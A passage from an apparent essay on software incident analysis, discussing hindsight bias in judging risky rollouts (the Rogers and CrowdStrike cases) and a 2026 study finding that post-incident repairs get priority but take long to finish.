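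Hochstein writes that it is easy to say afterwards that someone misjudged a risk, and harder to ask why the judgement made sense. The independent review gives the reason for Rogers' judgement, and it is a fault that Rogers could have found beforehand. Success in five phases is little evidence that a sixth phase making a different change will succeed, just as CrowdStrike's four successful updates were no evidence about field 21. A reviewer could have objected to the rating method without knowing anything about the filter.

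Repairs can take a long time to finish even after teams agree on them. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026), whose data include the Wikimedia Foundation's projects, reports that teams tended to give changes after an incident a higher priority than other work and abandoned fewer of them, but took longer to finish them. The researchers suggest that much of this work concerns infrastructure and configuration, where small details of the setting matter a great deal. Cloudflare's repairs were also unfinished when its next fault took effect in December 2025.
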